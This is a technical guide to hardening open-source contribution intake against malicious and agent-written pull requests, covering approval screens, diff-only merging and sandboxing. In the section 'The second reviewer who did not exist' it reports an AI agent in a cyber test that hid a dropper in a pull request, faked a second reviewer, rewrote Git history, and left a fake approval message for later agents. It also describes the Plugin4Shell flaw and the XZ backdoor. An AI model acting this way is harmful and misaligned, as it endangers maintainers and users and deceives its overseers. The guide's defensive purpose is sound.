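| Gaps | The scanner ran out of time on `parser.c` |
| Agent's findings, unverified | Possible missing check at line 40 of `settings.c` |

Resolved paths need their own row because Git stores a symbolic link as a short text containing the target's path. In a diff, a new link can look like a one-line text file, and a tired reviewer may miss it. The task comes from the project's own issue because the contributor writes the pull request description and can make the change sound narrower than it is. If a stranger also wrote the issue, the maintainer should restate the task in a sentence.

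Ordinary code should fill in every row except the task and the last one, using Git, the scanners and the quarantine record. It can describe the combined effect for patterns covered by a written rule, such as a new install script that calls a new file. If a language model writes that description, it belongs with the unverified findings. An empty combined-effect row doesn't mean there is no combined effect. The system that Hossain and colleagues built to trace such chains caught 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in their tests.

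The agent's findings go last because a fluent explanation can draw attention away from the facts above it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a simulated approver that decides from the agent's own text whenever the screen includes any. A trustworthy summary of the action protected this approver only when the designers removed the agent's explanation. Real maintainers presumably rely less on the agent's text, but there is little reason to take the risk. The screen should include warnings and leave out assurances, as with the scanner results that the pipeline passes to a model.

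The button's label should specify what it permits. "Approve commit 3f9c21e for merging" is harder to misread than "Approve". An unsure maintainer also needs options between yes and no, such as asking for a smaller change or calling in a second reviewer. Some products already have intermediate responses. In Cursor, for example, an administrator can have the tool allow an action, warn about it, require a further check or deny it (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

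### Attention falls as requests pile up

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Its first remedy was a sandbox where the agent could act without asking, which cut prompts by 84 per cent. An intake agent that can only read needs no such prompts, so the maintainers can save their attention for the three decisions.

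Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. So did 67 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

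Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more cautious either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The link remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The data are self-reported and come from a single point in time, so they can't establish cause, but they suggest that a security reminder on the approval screen would achieve little. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review, including running destructive commands and changing deployment settings.

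Reviewers of agent-written code also seem to become less strict as they do more reviews. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share asking for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of a person's reviews to the last.

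The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but reviewers would also have less to say about better code. Approval rates for pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the finding may not apply to code that strangers write themselves, though it is relevant to a project whose own agent proposes repairs. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and giving a second look to long runs of approvals by one person, but they tested neither.

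The size of a change affects how closely people read each part of it. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7 per cent. Over ten more files the odds fall to

$$0.913^{10} \approx 0.40$$

of their earlier value. If a file had a 30 per cent chance of a comment in a two-file pull request, it would have about a 15 per cent chance in one with twelve. Some of this decline is unsurprising, because a reviewer with three things to say will leave more files without a comment when there are more files. Reviewers can also read a file and say nothing about it.

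A file's position in the review also affects whether people find a bug in it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 participants in which people were 64 per cent more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. GitHub lists files alphabetically, and a contributor chooses the names of new files, so an attacker can try to put the harmful one near the end. In real projects the effect on quality was modest. Later bug fixes touched 56.7 per cent of files in first position and 61.5 per cent of those in thirtieth. These bugs were mostly ordinary mistakes, and nobody had arranged the files to hide them.

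An approval screen can counter this by listing the riskiest files first and letting the reviewer mark each file as read. A limit on pull request size is harder to justify from this evidence, because pull requests with around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes and very small ones did worse. Even a two-line change from a stranger therefore deserves a full reading.

The case for splitting unrelated work is clearer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that reviewers are more likely to miss an important change when a pull request mixes it with other tasks. This supports the file policy's rule of asking contributors to split up mixed pull requests.

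### The second reviewer who did not exist

In July 2026 the maintainer of a small open-source project had to judge a pull request with invented support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents open internet access, switched off the model makers' filters against cyberattacks, and told the agents to break into a simulated network. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it could get into the simulation through myNetwork, a real network scanner on GitHub.

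An account called miraholt31 opened a pull request, telling the maintainer that it fixed a crash and was ready to merge. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* explains that the bug fix looked legitimate but concealed a dropper, a program that downloads further malicious code. The agent tried three versions of the harmful code. These included code that avoided running on CI machines, so passing tests would not have helped the maintainer detect it.

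Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the pull request while looking for projects to contribute to and warned on the project's page that it contained malware. According to Reuters (2026), miraholt31 insisted that the change was harmless, and a second account, claiming to belong to a German engineer named Lena Brandt, agreed. The agent controlled both accounts. Willison quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the second would seem independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

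Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He tested the code in an isolated container and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it. Reports differ on whether he ran the test before his warning (Gooding) or after the two accounts had replied (SC Media, 2026). The code briefly gave the agent control inside the container, but the agent did not escape or obtain any credentials.

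The agent then changed the evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent replaced the harmful code with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accident. It also edited its earlier posts and rewrote the Git history. Meanwhile, it emailed two developers under invented names, and some of the emails urged a merge and release. It also left a fake bot message, meant for the next AI agent to read the page, saying the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged. The maintainer closed the pull request, citing security reasons.

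AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of real-world harm and cautions that the test conditions were unusual. It also says that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that alert people stopped them, not a technical control. In this case, a passer-by who wanted to improve his CV was the first to raise the alarm. It is impossible to know whether the maintainer would have found the dropper without him, and a project can't rely on a passer-by to catch an attack.

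### Rules for the maintainer's decision

Endorsements from unknown accounts should not count, because an attacker can create as many accounts as needed and have an agent write plausible comments from each one. The project should keep a list of reviewers whose approval counts, in a place that contributors can't edit, and the approval screen should ignore endorsements from anyone else. The author of a change can't be one of its reviewers, and neither can an AI agent.

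Warnings from unknown accounts should be treated differently, because a maintainer can check them against the code and a false one only wastes time. Demir was also a stranger to the project, and a rule to ignore all strangers would have silenced him. Attackers could use false warnings to delay honest work, so a warning should prompt a closer look but not decide the outcome.

Urgency is no reason to approve a contribution. When a contributor presses for a quick release, maintainers should take the same steps in the same order. If a serious flaw needs fixing that day, they can write the fix themselves or call in a second known reviewer sooner. They should base the decision only on what is in the pull request. A file that arrives by email goes to quarantine like any other contribution.

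Any new commit should cancel earlier approvals. Otherwise, a maintainer might approve one version and merge another, as could have happened in the myNetwork case when the code was replaced. The merge job must check that it is merging the approved content. The pipeline should also save the original commits and comments as they arrive, so that a contributor can't make an accurate warning look mistaken by rewriting the history.

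Sensitive files need two known reviewers. Such files include workflow and build files, dependency lists, agent instruction files, code that handles passwords or releases, and the list of reviewers. Each reviewer should record a decision before seeing the other's, so that neither assumes the other has done the checking. At least one should know that part of the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research in which modules with a larger share of inexpert reviewers tended to have more defects after release.

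A second reviewer adds hours of work, but may not add much delay if the project asks a group instead of one person. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) examined over 66,000 changes to the Firefox browser and found that requests to a group were associated with better reviews and no noticeable loss of speed. But Firefox has many paid developers, and a small project may have only one maintainer. That maintainer can ask a trusted colleague from a related project to review the change, or accept the source fix and leave the sensitive files unchanged. If the fix requires changes to those files, the maintainer can write them independently and ask the contributor only to test the result.

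## Merging only a reviewed text change

A maintainer approves the lines on the approval screen, but GitHub's merge button merges the whole branch, which can contain changes that those lines don't show. If a contributor adds a compiled file in one commit and deletes it in the next, the file doesn't appear in the pull request's diff, which compares only the start and end of the branch. An ordinary merge still copies both commits into the project's history, and anyone who later checks out the first commit gets the file.

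The diff-only merge path takes the contributor's change as text, applies it to a clean copy of the main codebase, and merges only the result that the maintainer approved, never the contributor's branch.

### The merge algorithm

1. Take the patch as text. The job fetches the commit under review without checking it out, and Git writes out the difference between that commit and the point where the contributor's branch left the main branch.
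2. Parse the patch into a list of files, each with its path, its old and new modes, and its changed lines. If the parser can't account for every line, the job stops.
3. Reject binary content, links, submodule changes and unexpected permission bits.
4. Check each path against the file policy, and check the number of files and the total size.
5. Apply the patch to a clean copy of the trusted base, which is a recorded commit on the project's main branch.
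6. Compute the diff again, this time between the base and the result. The maintainer reads this version, and the approval covers nothing else.
7. After the approval, a separate job with narrow write access applies the approved text to a new copy of the same base and compares the result with the approved one.
8. If they match and the main branch is still at that base, the job merges the result as a single commit.

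The approval record needs three values to tie the decision to exact content: the base's identifier, a SHA-256 hash of the approved diff, and the identifier of the resulting tree. A tree is Git's record of a complete folder. Its identifier is a hash that depends on the name, mode and contents of every file inside, so one value covers the entire codebase. If $B$ is the base, $P$ the approved patch and $T$ the approved tree, the writing job requires

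$$\text{apply}(P, B) = T \quad \text{and} \quad \text{diff}(B, T) = P.$$

The first condition fails if Git applies the patch differently than it did before. The second catches a mistake in the record, such as a tree identifier left over from an earlier version of the contribution. A contributor can't change what is merged by pushing another commit after the approval, because the writing job doesn't read the branch again.

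If another change reaches the main branch first, the base is out of date and the pipeline goes back to step 5. A project with a few merges a day can ask the maintainer to review the change again. A busier project might let an approval stand when the intervening merges touched none of the same files. This is riskier, because the contribution may call a function whose behaviour another merge has just changed, and neither diff would show the problem.

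By default, `git diff` detects renames and shows a moved file as two paths without its contents. A file that does nothing in a test folder may run automatically in a build folder, so the job should turn rename detection off to show every line of the moved file as an addition. For steps 5 and 7, `git apply --cached` changes only Git's index, the list from which it makes a commit, so the job creates no working files for a hook or filter to act on.

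Git records four modes for the entries in a patch:

| Mode | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100644 | Ordinary file | Accept |
| 100755 | File that the system may run as a program | Reject unless the policy expects a program at that path |
| 120000 | Symbolic link | Reject |
| 160000 | Submodule | Reject, and review the other repository separately |

A mode change is easy to overlook because Git shows it as two short header lines with no added or removed text. Binary content can also look harmless to a simple check, since Git can encode it in a patch as lines of printable characters that nobody can read. The job should reject such blocks and also examine the bytes itself, because a `.gitattributes` file in the repository can make Git treat a binary file as text.

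The path check should refuse absolute paths, any path that contains "..", and any folder called `.git`, in any capitalisation. It also has to recognise a bare repository under another name. *Spring 2026 AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw in the Cursor editor that relied on a bare repository hidden in an ordinary folder such as `vendor/.git-internal`, with a hook inside. All the files such a repository needs can be text, so the type check would let them through. A folder that contains a `HEAD` file beside `objects` and `refs` is a good reason to stop the merge.

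### A bug fix with a forbidden file

The following patch fixes a crash that occurs when a settings file is missing. It also adds a second file.

```
diff --git a/src/settings.py b/src/settings.py
index 4b1c9e2..a07d3f5 100644
--- a/src/settings.py
+++ b/src/settings.py
@@ -12,3 +12,5 @@
 def load(path):
+    if not os.path.exists(path):
+        return {}
     with open(path) as f:
         return json.load(f)
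diff --git a/config/default.json b/config/default.json
new file mode 120000
index 0000000..8c2f6d1
--- /dev/null
+++ b/config/default.json
@@ -0,0 +1 @@
+../.github/workflows/release.yml
\ No newline at end of file
```

The parser finds two files. `src/settings.py` is an ordinary text file in a permitted folder, and the change adds two lines to it. `config/default.json` has mode 120000, which makes it a symbolic link to the workflow that publishes releases. A check of names and contents alone would accept it, because its name is harmless and it contains one line of readable text. If a developer later ran a program that saved its default settings to that path, the program would overwrite the workflow in the developer's copy, and the developer might commit the overwritten workflow along with other work.

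The job rejects the whole patch and reports the file and the rule. If it dropped only the link, the maintainer would be approving something the contributor never submitted, and the fix might depend on the missing file. The contributor resubmits the two-line fix alone. The new patch passes, Git applies it to the base, and the maintainer sees a recomputed diff with two added lines. The approval record stores that diff's hash and the resulting tree, and the writing job merges only if it can reproduce both.

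### GitHub's staged output

GitHub's Agentic Workflows separates proposing a change from writing it in much the same way. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so the agent has a read-only view of the project and can only record requests, such as "open a pull request with this change". After the agent exits, ordinary code removes operations the project hasn't allowed, limits their number, and strips secrets and unwanted links from the text. The threat detection job runs next, and then a job with write permission carries out the remaining requests.

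GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, turns this into requirements. No agent job may have write permission, and each writing job should get only the permissions its own operations need. Requests must go through GitHub's artifact storage, never through environment variables, a network connection or a shared folder. The draft notes that an agent can still produce something plausible but inappropriate within these limits.

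GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how an agent's code changes become a pull request. The system exports the agent's commits as a patch file. A separate job checks out the target repository, fetches the latest base branch, applies the patch to a new branch with `git am --3way`, pushes that branch and opens a pull request. The `--3way` option lets Git merge the patch with newer changes. If that causes a conflict, the job applies the patch to the commit where the agent started, and a person can see the conflict in the pull request.

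A three-way merge does no harm before the review, because the maintainer reads the result. After approval, it can produce a result that differs from the one the maintainer read, so the job that writes the change in a diff-only merge path should use a plain `git apply`, which fails if the surrounding lines don't match.

GitHub's documentation gave these defaults in May 2026. GitHub changes the system often, so a team should check them against the version it runs.

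| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Patch size | At most 1,024 KB |
| Files in a patch | At most 100 |
| Pull requests per run | 1 |
| State of the new pull request | Draft, which the agent cannot override |
| Change to a protected file | The request fails |
| Automatic tests on the new pull request | Do not start |

GitHub protects dependency lists, lock files, workflow files, agent instruction files, `CODEOWNERS` (which names required reviewers), common documents such as the README, and every top-level folder whose name begins with a dot. The published table doesn't list Makefiles, C build scripts or Rust's `Cargo.toml`. A project that uses them can set `allowed-files`, which blocks any path not on the project's own list. A patch must pass both this check and the protected-file check, which run independently.

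GitHub describes the export as a patch file, but an example on the same page gives the default transport format as `bundle`, which packs Git objects into a binary file. The alternative, `am`, sends the patch as text. A team that wants every later check to run on the same text the maintainer reads should set `am` explicitly.

Projects can add their own checks to the threat detection job, which makes the patch available as a file. Projects need to write these checks carefully. An example in GitHub's documentation in April 2026 uses a small model, LlamaGuard 3, to classify the agent's output, and accepts the output if the model's reply contains "safe". LlamaGuard replies with either "safe" or "unsafe", and because "unsafe" contains "safe", an unsafe verdict would also pass.

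The November version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists an experimental operation that merges pull requests once certain "policy gates" pass, and another that approves a waiting workflow run. An intake pipeline should leave both off, because they would let an agent request decisions that the pipeline reserves for a maintainer. Under the same documentation's rule for attachments, the unprivileged side reads the file, refuses links and invalid text, and passes on only the contents, so the privileged job never opens a path that an agent chose. The writing job in a merge path should treat a contributor's paths the same way.

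### What an outsider's patch needs in addition

GitHub's staged output applies only to changes that the project's own agent proposes, not to a stranger's pull request. The stranger's branch already exists on a fork, nobody has checked it against the protected files, and a maintainer can merge it with one click. A project has to add several controls to cover this case.

The project first needs a branch rule that lets only the merge job's account update the main branch, with no exception for administrators. Without this rule, someone in a hurry will use the ordinary merge button and skip the checks. The project then needs a separate job to run the checks in steps 1 to 6. This job starts from a pull request number and a commit identifier, and its own code comes from the main branch.

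The merge job's token should permit changes to this repository's contents and nothing else. GitHub's standard workflow token can't be given permission to change workflow files; only a separately registered app can have that permission. A merge job that uses the standard token therefore can't alter a release workflow, even if every earlier check fails. The job shouldn't build or test anything, because it has write access.

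Applying a patch as a new commit removes the contributor's signature. GitHub will also probably mark the pull request as closed, not merged, because the contributor's commits never reached the main branch. The job can put the contributor's name in the author field and post a link to the new commit. A maintainer should write or read the commit message, since later agents may read it.

A small project can use a simpler version in which the maintainer merges by hand. The job applies the checked patch to a new branch in the project's own repository and opens a second pull request from that branch. The maintainer reviews and merges the second pull request, and a rule cancels the approval if anyone pushes again. This still keeps the contributor's branch, with its hidden intermediate commits, out of the project.

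### Rebuilding what a reviewer can't read

Projects have good reasons to keep some files that a text-only merge process rejects or that nobody can review line by line. In most cases, the contributor can submit readable source and a trusted job can generate the file from it.

The pipeline ignores any lock file in a contribution and generates a new one from the contributor's edited dependency list. The job that does this has no secrets and runs with installation scripts turned off. In an npm project, the command is `npm install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts`. The maintainer then reviews the changes in package names, versions and download addresses. The new lock file may select the newest permitted release of each package. Attackers sometimes control a package for only minutes or hours, so refusing releases less than a few days old avoids many of these attacks, although urgent security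 fixes need an exception.

The installer also has to use the lock file. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports a case from the security company Corelight, where an administrator's workstation started a tool server pinned to one release. The launcher ignored the project's lock file and selected the dependencies again each time it rebuilt the environment. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. Corelight then installed five servers once each from lock files that contained hashes. Over two weeks and 457 starts, every package list stayed the same. However, 40 packages in one server were older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, so someone has to review and renew the lock file regularly.

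Generated source code is handled similarly: the job runs the main branch's generator on the approved input and discards the contributor's copy of the output. If the contribution changes the generator, the maintainers should merge that change first and then regenerate the output, so that unreviewed code never produces files for the main codebase. Output that nobody can read, such as compressed JavaScript, is better left out of the repository and built at release time.

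A short script can replace many binary test files. This one makes a damaged file in the `.xz` compression format:

```
import lzma
data = lzma.compress(b"hello " * 100)
with open("bad-ending.xz", "wb") as f:
    f.write(data[:-1] + b"?")
```

An `.xz` file always ends with the letter Z, so a script can make an invalid test file by replacing the last byte, and a reviewer can see exactly what is wrong with it. A script that contains a long block of encoded data should be rejected just as a binary file would be, because reviewers can't read the data. Some fixtures can't be generated by a script, such as a photograph from a particular camera that crashes the decoder. The project can keep those in a separate store and fetch them by hash on an isolated test machine, where no release build can reach them.

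Vendored code is source code that a project copies from another project into its own repository. A contributor who wants to update it should supply only the name, version and address. The job then fetches the files from the original repository at a hash the maintainer obtained there, because a contributor could supply a hash that matches whatever files they wanted to send. A matching hash shows that the files came from the original repository, but this is little help if that repository is malicious. Local changes should go in a separate patch that people can read.

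### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

Requesting a particular commit hash doesn't guarantee that the right files arrive. On 17 September 2026 the company Air Security disclosed a flaw it calls Plugin4Shell, which affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and the Gemini CLI. All four can install plugins from a catalogue that pins each plugin to a commit. The agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked what they got (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

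A Git commit identifier is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits, and Git allows a branch to have the same name. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository can create a branch named after the pinned commit, put different code on it and make that branch the default. `git checkout` then selects the branch instead of the commit, and the agent reports that it has installed the reviewed version. In a variant of this problem, the Gemini CLI used a default branch named `FETCH_HEAD` instead of the commit it had just fetched.

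Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a catalogue moves a pin to a newer commit, the swap can therefore reach people who installed the plugin long ago, without their clicking anything. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, but that may not be hard. Air Security says it found 925 agent skills, a related kind of add-on, that someone had taken over from their original maintainers. The company sells protection against such attacks, so its wider claims deserve some caution, but two vendors changed their products in response to the flaw.

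Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found an entry in the Codex change log about verifying plugin checkouts, but no mention of the fix in Claude Code's release notes. Users who read release notes to decide when to update would have missed the Claude Code fix. Google is retiring the Gemini CLI and won't repair it, and Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when Air Security published. GitHub replied that its platform refuses branch names that imitate commit identifiers. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' answer that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow these branch names.

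The fix is one line of code that runs after the checkout and stops unless the commit present matches the pin. Step 7 of the merge algorithm applies the same test to a contribution. The job that fetches vendored code needs the test too, particularly when the origin isn't on GitHub.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2024 a trusted maintainer used it to distribute a backdoor that could have given an attacker full control of many Linux servers through their remote login service. The case is a good test of diff-only merging because the attack combined binary files, readable changes and a release that differed from the public source.

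Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils on 29 October 2021. According to The Hacker News' *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), the early changes were minor and harmless, and Jia Tan gradually earned the project's trust. Other accounts, apparently part of the same operation, complained that the lead maintainer was too slow. *liblzma foss and free backdoors* describes how the maintainer was in poor mental health and how this pressure helped Jia Tan become a co-maintainer who could change the build files and tests and publish releases.

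In 2023 OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software with random input, received a request to turn off a feature called ifunc when building XZ. Dubex (2024) notes the suspicion that this was meant to hide the later changes. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added two compressed files to the repository as test data, with parts of the backdoor hidden inside. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* points out that none of the tests used the files.

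The trigger was in XZ's release archives, in a build file that wasn't in the Git repository. C projects often include extra build files in their release archives so that users don't have to run the tools that generate them. According to an explanation reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, the XZ archives contained a version of `build-to-host.m4` very different from the original. A message to the Openwall security mailing list (2024) adds that an earlier commit had set Git to ignore a file of that name, which would keep it out of the list of new files on a developer's machine.

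When someone built XZ from the archive, the altered file searched the source folder for a pattern of characters, and one of the two test files matched. The build extracted a script from that file, and the script extracted the compiled backdoor from the other. The script altered the build instructions for the compression library, according to the original report quoted on Openwall. The engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 and reported it on 29 March, before most systems had installed either version.

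| Part of the attack | Would the diff-only merge path have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Two test files with hidden code | Yes, unless a maintainer granted an exception |
| Instruction to ignore `build-to-host.m4` | No. It was a short, readable and ordinary-looking change |
| Altered build file in the release archive | No. It never went through a merge |
| Request to turn off a feature in fuzz testing | No. It was readable, plausible and in another project |
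| Promotion to co-maintainer | No. It would have made the attacker a reviewer |

Blocking the test files would have broken this version of the attack, because the build script would have found nothing to extract. But the project would quite likely have made an exception, since a compression library needs damaged files for its tests and Jia Tan could have approved it. If the project had required a readable script for each test file, the attacker would have had to show in code where the contents came from. The attacker could also have moved the hidden data into the release archive, where merge rules don't apply.

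A separate release rule would close that gap by requiring a job to build the archive from the merged commit. Other people can then repeat the build and compare the results. No maintainer should be able to upload an archive made on their own machine. The project can likewise fetch vendored code from the upstream repository rather than the release archive, which may contain files that the repository does not.

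The hardest part to defend against is that the attacker was a co-maintainer. A second known reviewer would have helped only if that person was independent and had time to read the build files, and XZ had very few people who could do so. A co-maintainer with administrator rights might also have been able to disable the merge path.

### What a readable diff can still hide

The diff-only merge path guarantees that the maintainer had the chance to read every line that entered the codebase, but not that they understood it. Static inspection can check for invisible characters and for code that fetches its instructions later, as the 0DIN setup script does, but a change can deceive a reviewer without using either.

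A diff normally shows three unchanged lines on either side of each edit. Suppose a contributor removes a length check from a function and explains, truthfully, that the function's only current caller already checks the length. Two months later, the same person adds a second caller that doesn't. Both patches are short and have sound explanations when submitted, and the flaw exists only when they are combined. The second diff doesn't show the function that lost its check. A reviewer who opens the whole file and looks up the functions it calls is more likely to notice the problem.

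Things are easy to miss in a very large change. GitHub's default limit of 1,024 KB allows about 26,000 lines of 40 characters each. Reading them at a generous 500 lines an hour would take more than 50 hours. The limit protects the system from oversized output and doesn't indicate how much a person can review. A project can reasonably refuse a change that no maintainer is willing to read in full. If most of the lines are generated, the contributor can submit the source and let a job produce the rest.

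GitHub's review page also collapses some files, including very large ones and those it recognises as generated, so a reviewer has to click to see their contents. A `linguist-generated` rule in `.gitattributes` marks any matching file as generated. Many projects have such a rule because it is useful for lock files. An attacker could hide handwritten code by putting it in a folder that an existing rule covers, or by adding a new rule in an earlier contribution that looks harmless.

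The file policy should therefore hold changes to `.gitattributes`, which GitHub doesn't name among its protected files. The approval screen should ignore the setting and show the diff the pipeline computed, with every file expanded. If a file really is generated, the job can regenerate it and report whether the two copies match. If they don't match, or if no generator exists, the maintainer has to read the file like any other source file.

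## What the controls cost and how to test them

Of the pipeline's rules, the ban on running contributions hinders the agent most, because an agent that can't run code can't run tests. Coding agents rely heavily on tests. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 published logs of agents repairing bugs.

Engineers disagree about whether to accept this drawback. Some would have the agent read the code without running it. Others would let it run the code in a disposable virtual machine that has no secrets and no open network access.

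### The case for reading only

Lin and colleagues gave three coding agents 200 real bugs from Python projects such as Django, and varied only how much the agents could execute. Claude Code and Codex fixed an average of 1.25 percentage points more bugs with unlimited execution than when told not to run tests, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. Without running tests, Claude Code used 56 per cent fewer tokens and finished in about half the time, though Codex saved much less.

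At first the ban was only an instruction, backed up by leaving the projects' dependencies uninstalled. Claude Code sometimes ignored it and got a usable test result about 0.4 times per bug, compared with about 5 times when it could run anything. Lin and colleagues then blocked the commands in the harness for 100 of the bugs. Claude Code fixed 63 of them, and 67 when it had full access.

The agents lost so little partly because their own tests were of little use. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the incorrect repairs by Claude Code and Codex had passed the agent's own checks and failed only the benchmark's official tests. In more than half of all cases, the agent made a single edit and never revised it.

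The experiment is too small to show that the loss is negligible. Only one of the six comparisons met the researchers' standard of equivalence, which required ruling out a gap of more than five points. The models may also have seen these well-known bugs in training. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller open model trained before one of the two bug collections appeared. It fixed only about one bug in ten with or without tests, so its success rate had little room to fall.

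Careful reading also works fairly well for reviewing code, which is a different task from repairing it. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked models to predict, without running any code, whether two patches would give the same test results. One pair of patches changed how Django prints a two-digit year. A model reading the code normally assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and called the patches equivalent. But the file defined its own `format`, which expects a date, so one patch would crash.

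Ugare and Chandra's remedy is a template that requires the model to write down what each patch changes and trace each test through the code before concluding. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78 to 89 per cent but took nearly three times as many steps. On 200 ordinary patches, accuracy reached 93 per cent, but the model could compare each patch with a known correct fix, which a maintainer reviewing a stranger's pull request doesn't have. Many of the remaining errors came from incomplete tracing or from guessing what an outside library does from its function names. Providing the dependencies' source through the text-only service should reduce the guessing.

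### The case for an isolated run

The best evidence for running code rather than only reading it comes from research on security flaws. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that attacks a program with hostile inputs and records what it does. A model then judges the record instead of the source code. GPT-5.2 judged 88 per cent of the records correctly, but only 61 per cent of cases when it worked from the source code.

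The difference also appeared in repairs. Le and colleagues had a small model revise its own code for five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback, and graded the results with hidden tests. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Feedback | Improvement it reported | Real change in programs that were both working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Records of attacks on the running program | +33.3 | +25.2 |
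| CodeQL's findings | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model reading the source | +16.0 | 0 |
| Tests and expected answers written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

In the third row, the code passed the reading model's checks more often but got no safer, which is a warning for a static-only pipeline. The fourth row shows that running code is not enough if a model has to guess the right answers. Le and colleagues' method produced much smaller gains on whole repositories, where the share of tasks passing the security tests rose by 3 to 5 percentage points.

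Models wrote all of this code, and its flaws were accidental. A malicious contributor can delay the harmful action or hide it from test machines, so Taylor and colleagues treat the results of isolated runs as evidence for a reviewer rather than a verdict.

*Preflight* (2026) describes a system that monitors software in an isolated run and signs a certificate marking it clean, suspicious or malicious. A small second program checks the signature, the certificate's age and the software's hashes, and allows execution only if these checks pass and the verdict is clean. The designers also tried to have GPT-5.4 write the verdicts for five incidents, but every request was too long for the model, so fixed rules decided all five. Separating the evidence from the decision is a good idea, but these rules count software with no critical findings as clean, which is too lenient for a stranger's code. Le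 and colleagues at least keep a separate result for programs on which no valid attack ran.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a general trade-off between running code, which requires setup for each project and can give brittle results, and reading it, which takes little effort but is less reliable. In an intake pipeline, the choice matters most for agents that write repairs, which may lose a few fixes in a hundred without running tests. Reviewers of code that handles passwords or untrusted input also have good reason to want it run somewhere.

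### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or in the program that sets up the isolation can let code escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, and an attacker who takes over that kernel must still get past the software that runs the virtual machine.

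In November 2025 the maintainers of runc, a widely used program for starting containers, disclosed three flaws that allowed "full container breakouts", according to the advisory on the Openwall list. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) explains that an attacker could exploit them through a container's mount settings, including those in a Dockerfile, a text file of build instructions that a stranger can easily include in a pull request. A project that builds outside images in containers on its own server would have been exposed.

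| Boundary | Kernel | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox or ordinary container | Shared with the host | One kernel flaw can expose the host | Starts quickly |
| gVisor, which handles a container's system calls in a separate program | Partly separated | Weaker or at least different guarantees from a full virtual machine | Some slowing of system calls |
| Virtual machine, including the small, fast-starting kind called a microVM | Its own | Flaws in the virtualisation software, and anything the host shares with it | Boot time and memory |

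NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for agents that run code, and notes that the overhead is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Teams don't have to build these virtual machines themselves. Docker (2026) released disposable microVM sandboxes for coding agents in January, and Docker's *Why MicroVMs* describes each as having its own kernel and its own copy of Docker's container service. These are a vendor's statements about its own product. For a small project, a `pull_request` job without secrets on GitHub's own runners provides most of the isolation, but it doesn't block network access.

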